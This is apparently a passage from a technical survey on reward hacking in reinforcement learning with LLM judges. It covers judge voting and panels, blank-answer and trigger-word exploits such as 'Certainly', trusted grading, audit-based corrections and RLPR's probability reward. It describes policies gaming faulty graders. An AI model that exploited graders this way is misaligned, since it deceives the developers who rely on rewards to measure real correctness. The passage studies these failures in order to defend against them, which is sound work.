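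Majority voting reduces errors only when the judge is usually right. If a judge accepts a wrong answer 30% of the time and its five verdicts are independent, the majority accepts it 16% of the time. If the judge's rate is 60%, the majority's is 68%. Voting therefore makes the judge's consistent mistakes more frequent, and those are the mistakes a policy can exploit. Grading also takes five times as much compute, plus whatever the extra reasoning uses.

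### Panels of different judges

A panel can use different models instead of repeated verdicts from one. The benefit depends on the voting rule. Suppose two judges each have an FPR and an FNR of 10%, and their errors are independent. If an answer needs both votes, the FPR falls to 1% but the FNR rises to 19%, and Youden's index stays at 0.80. This can still be worthwhile when false positives are the greater danger, for example on hard questions. Requiring both votes also means that the second judge only needs to run on answers the first accepts.

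Taking the majority vote of three such judges would lower both error rates, but real judges make too many of the same mistakes for voting to help much, as Kohli found with a panel of nine.

Judges share exploitable weaknesses too. Zhao and colleagues submitted a single blank space as the answer to competition mathematics problems. LLaMA3-70B accepted it 92% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 70%, *General-Reasoner*'s judge 67% and Claude 4 Sonnet 58%. A majority vote among any three of these judges would often have accepted it. Su and colleagues' judge accepted it 0.2% of the time, so giving it a veto would have stopped nearly all of these errors. One judge known to be hard to fool is probably more useful than several general-purpose ones.

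Statistical methods can also estimate what the judges' errors have in common and give less weight to votes that add little information. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two kinds of near-empty answer. In Kohli's data, though, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one made up of independent judges. Neither study used its panel to train a policy.

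### Occasional grading by a trusted source

All of these remedies depend on models that can be wrong. A developer can instead replace the faulty grader with a trusted one, such as an exact checker, on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this in arithmetic experiments with a deliberately faulty checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, exact grading on every tenth step allowed policies that would otherwise have plateaued to reach a good score, though with a delay. Preventing collapse required exact grading on every second step, and even then the policies kept writing the trigger.

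GRPO compares answers within a group, which may explain why collapse is harder to prevent. Once every answer contains a trigger, the faulty checker accepts them all, so the advantages are zero and only the trusted steps change the policy. If the trigger is "Certainly", the policy still does the sums and gets some right and some wrong, so the trusted steps can teach it arithmetic, though they don't discourage the trigger. If the trigger is "python", nearly every answer is wrong and the trusted checker rejects the whole group. The advantages are then zero on the trusted steps too, and the policy can't recover. Trusted grading has to happen often enough to stop the policy before it reaches that point.

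Whether trusted grading is practical depends on who does it. In a run with eight million verdicts, using it on one step in ten requires 800,000 trusted verdicts, and using it on one step in two requires four million. A stronger model could supply that many, but it is too many for clinicians.

### Auditing some of the accepted answers

Moya and colleagues use trusted labels more sparingly. An *audit* checks whether an accepted answer is correct. The program then computes the policy change that would make the errors found by audits less likely, and adds it to the ordinary update.

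This change could also make correct answers less likely, because the same parameters produce both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of it that would affect how often the judge accepts the policy's answers. If the judge never rejects a correct answer, then

share accepted = share correct + share wrongly accepted

If the correction leaves the left side unchanged, any fall in wrongly accepted answers produces an equal rise in correct ones. This equality is exact only for very small updates.

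The researchers tested the method on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The faulty checker looked at only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were correct and 30% copied the hint. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds and repeated each setting five times.

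| Share of accepted answers audited | Correct after training |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| One quarter | 95.2% |
| All | 97.2% |

Without audits, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, so the reward looked almost perfect. Running only a quarter of the audits had nearly the full effect, probably because every exploit involved copying the hint in the same way. Each audited case also helped to correct the unaudited ones. A medical judge, however, makes many kinds of mistakes, and audits that expose one kind may do little to correct another.

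The theory also assumes accurate audits and no false negatives. If the judge rejects some correct answers, the correction can reduce the number of wrongly accepted answers while the policy's overall accuracy falls.

A simpler approach would give each error exposed by an audit a reward of 0. If a quarter of accepted answers were audited, an exploit would still earn 0.75 on average, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Training would still favor correct answers, but less strongly.

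Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers would still take a lot of work. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run involved more than five million answers. If a judge accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of those would take about 670,000 labels. At one minute each, that is more than five years of full-time work for a doctor. Medical developers would need to audit far fewer answers or use a stronger model as the auditor, which would also make mistakes.

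Choosing carefully what to check can reduce the number of checks needed. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that used the policy's most common answer to each question as the reference. Adding true labels for 20% of the questions prevented collapse when the researchers chose the questions deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. For a judge, measuring exposure before training could show which kinds of answer to audit first.

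### Using the policy's own probabilities

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, do without a judge but keep the reference answer. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer as usual. A program then removes the answer, puts the reference in its place and calculates the probability that the policy gives to each token of the reference. If the reasoning leads towards the reference, these probabilities should be high. The reward is

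reward = average probability with the reasoning − average probability without it

with negative results set to 0. The calculation needs no separate model, and the policy doesn't have to write any more text.

Averaging the token probabilities, rather than multiplying them, was essential. If the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.0063 and their average is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the average only to 0.55. Before training, the policy scored 41.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems. After Yu and colleagues trained it with a reward based on the average, it scored 55.4%, compared with 33.5% when they used the product.

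They trained three models on up to 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. The table gives average scores over seven tests:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based reward | Policy's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

The method beat the rule in every comparison, but the difference was clear only for Llama. It also beat *General-Reasoner*'s 7B model, which was trained with the 1.5B judge and scored 52.0. But a different team trained that model with its own setup, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

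Yu and colleagues also compared the rewards with human labels on 50 general questions that had both correct and wrong answers. They measured how often a correct answer got a higher reward than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The result was 0.61 for the rule, 0.69 for the 1.5B judge and, as Gupta and Joshi report, about 0.90 for the probabilities. For a yes-or-no judge, 0.69 corresponds to a Youden's index of only 0.38. The probabilities therefore beat a weak judge, and a strong general model might have done much better than that judge.

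Near-empty answers shouldn't work against this reward, because without any reasoning the two averages are about the same and the reward is close to 0. Synonyms remain a problem. Suppose the reference is "myocardial infarction", each word is one token, and the average probability without reasoning is 0.65. The rewards might then look like this:

| Reasoning leads to | "myocardial" | "infarction" | Average | Reward |
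|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Heart attack | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |

The second word is almost certain once the first is given, so it provides no information about the reasoning. The first word depends on which term the policy chooses as well as on its diagnosis, so "heart attack" receives no more reward than a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi confirm that such rewards give correct paraphrases too little credit. Adding equivalent answers to the reference helped a related method only slightly.

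The reward also doesn't depend on the answer the policy wrote, because the program replaces it with the reference answer before calculating the reward. If good reasoning ends in a wrong answer, training reinforces both. And if the reference answer is wrong, reasoning that makes it seem likely gets a higher reward.
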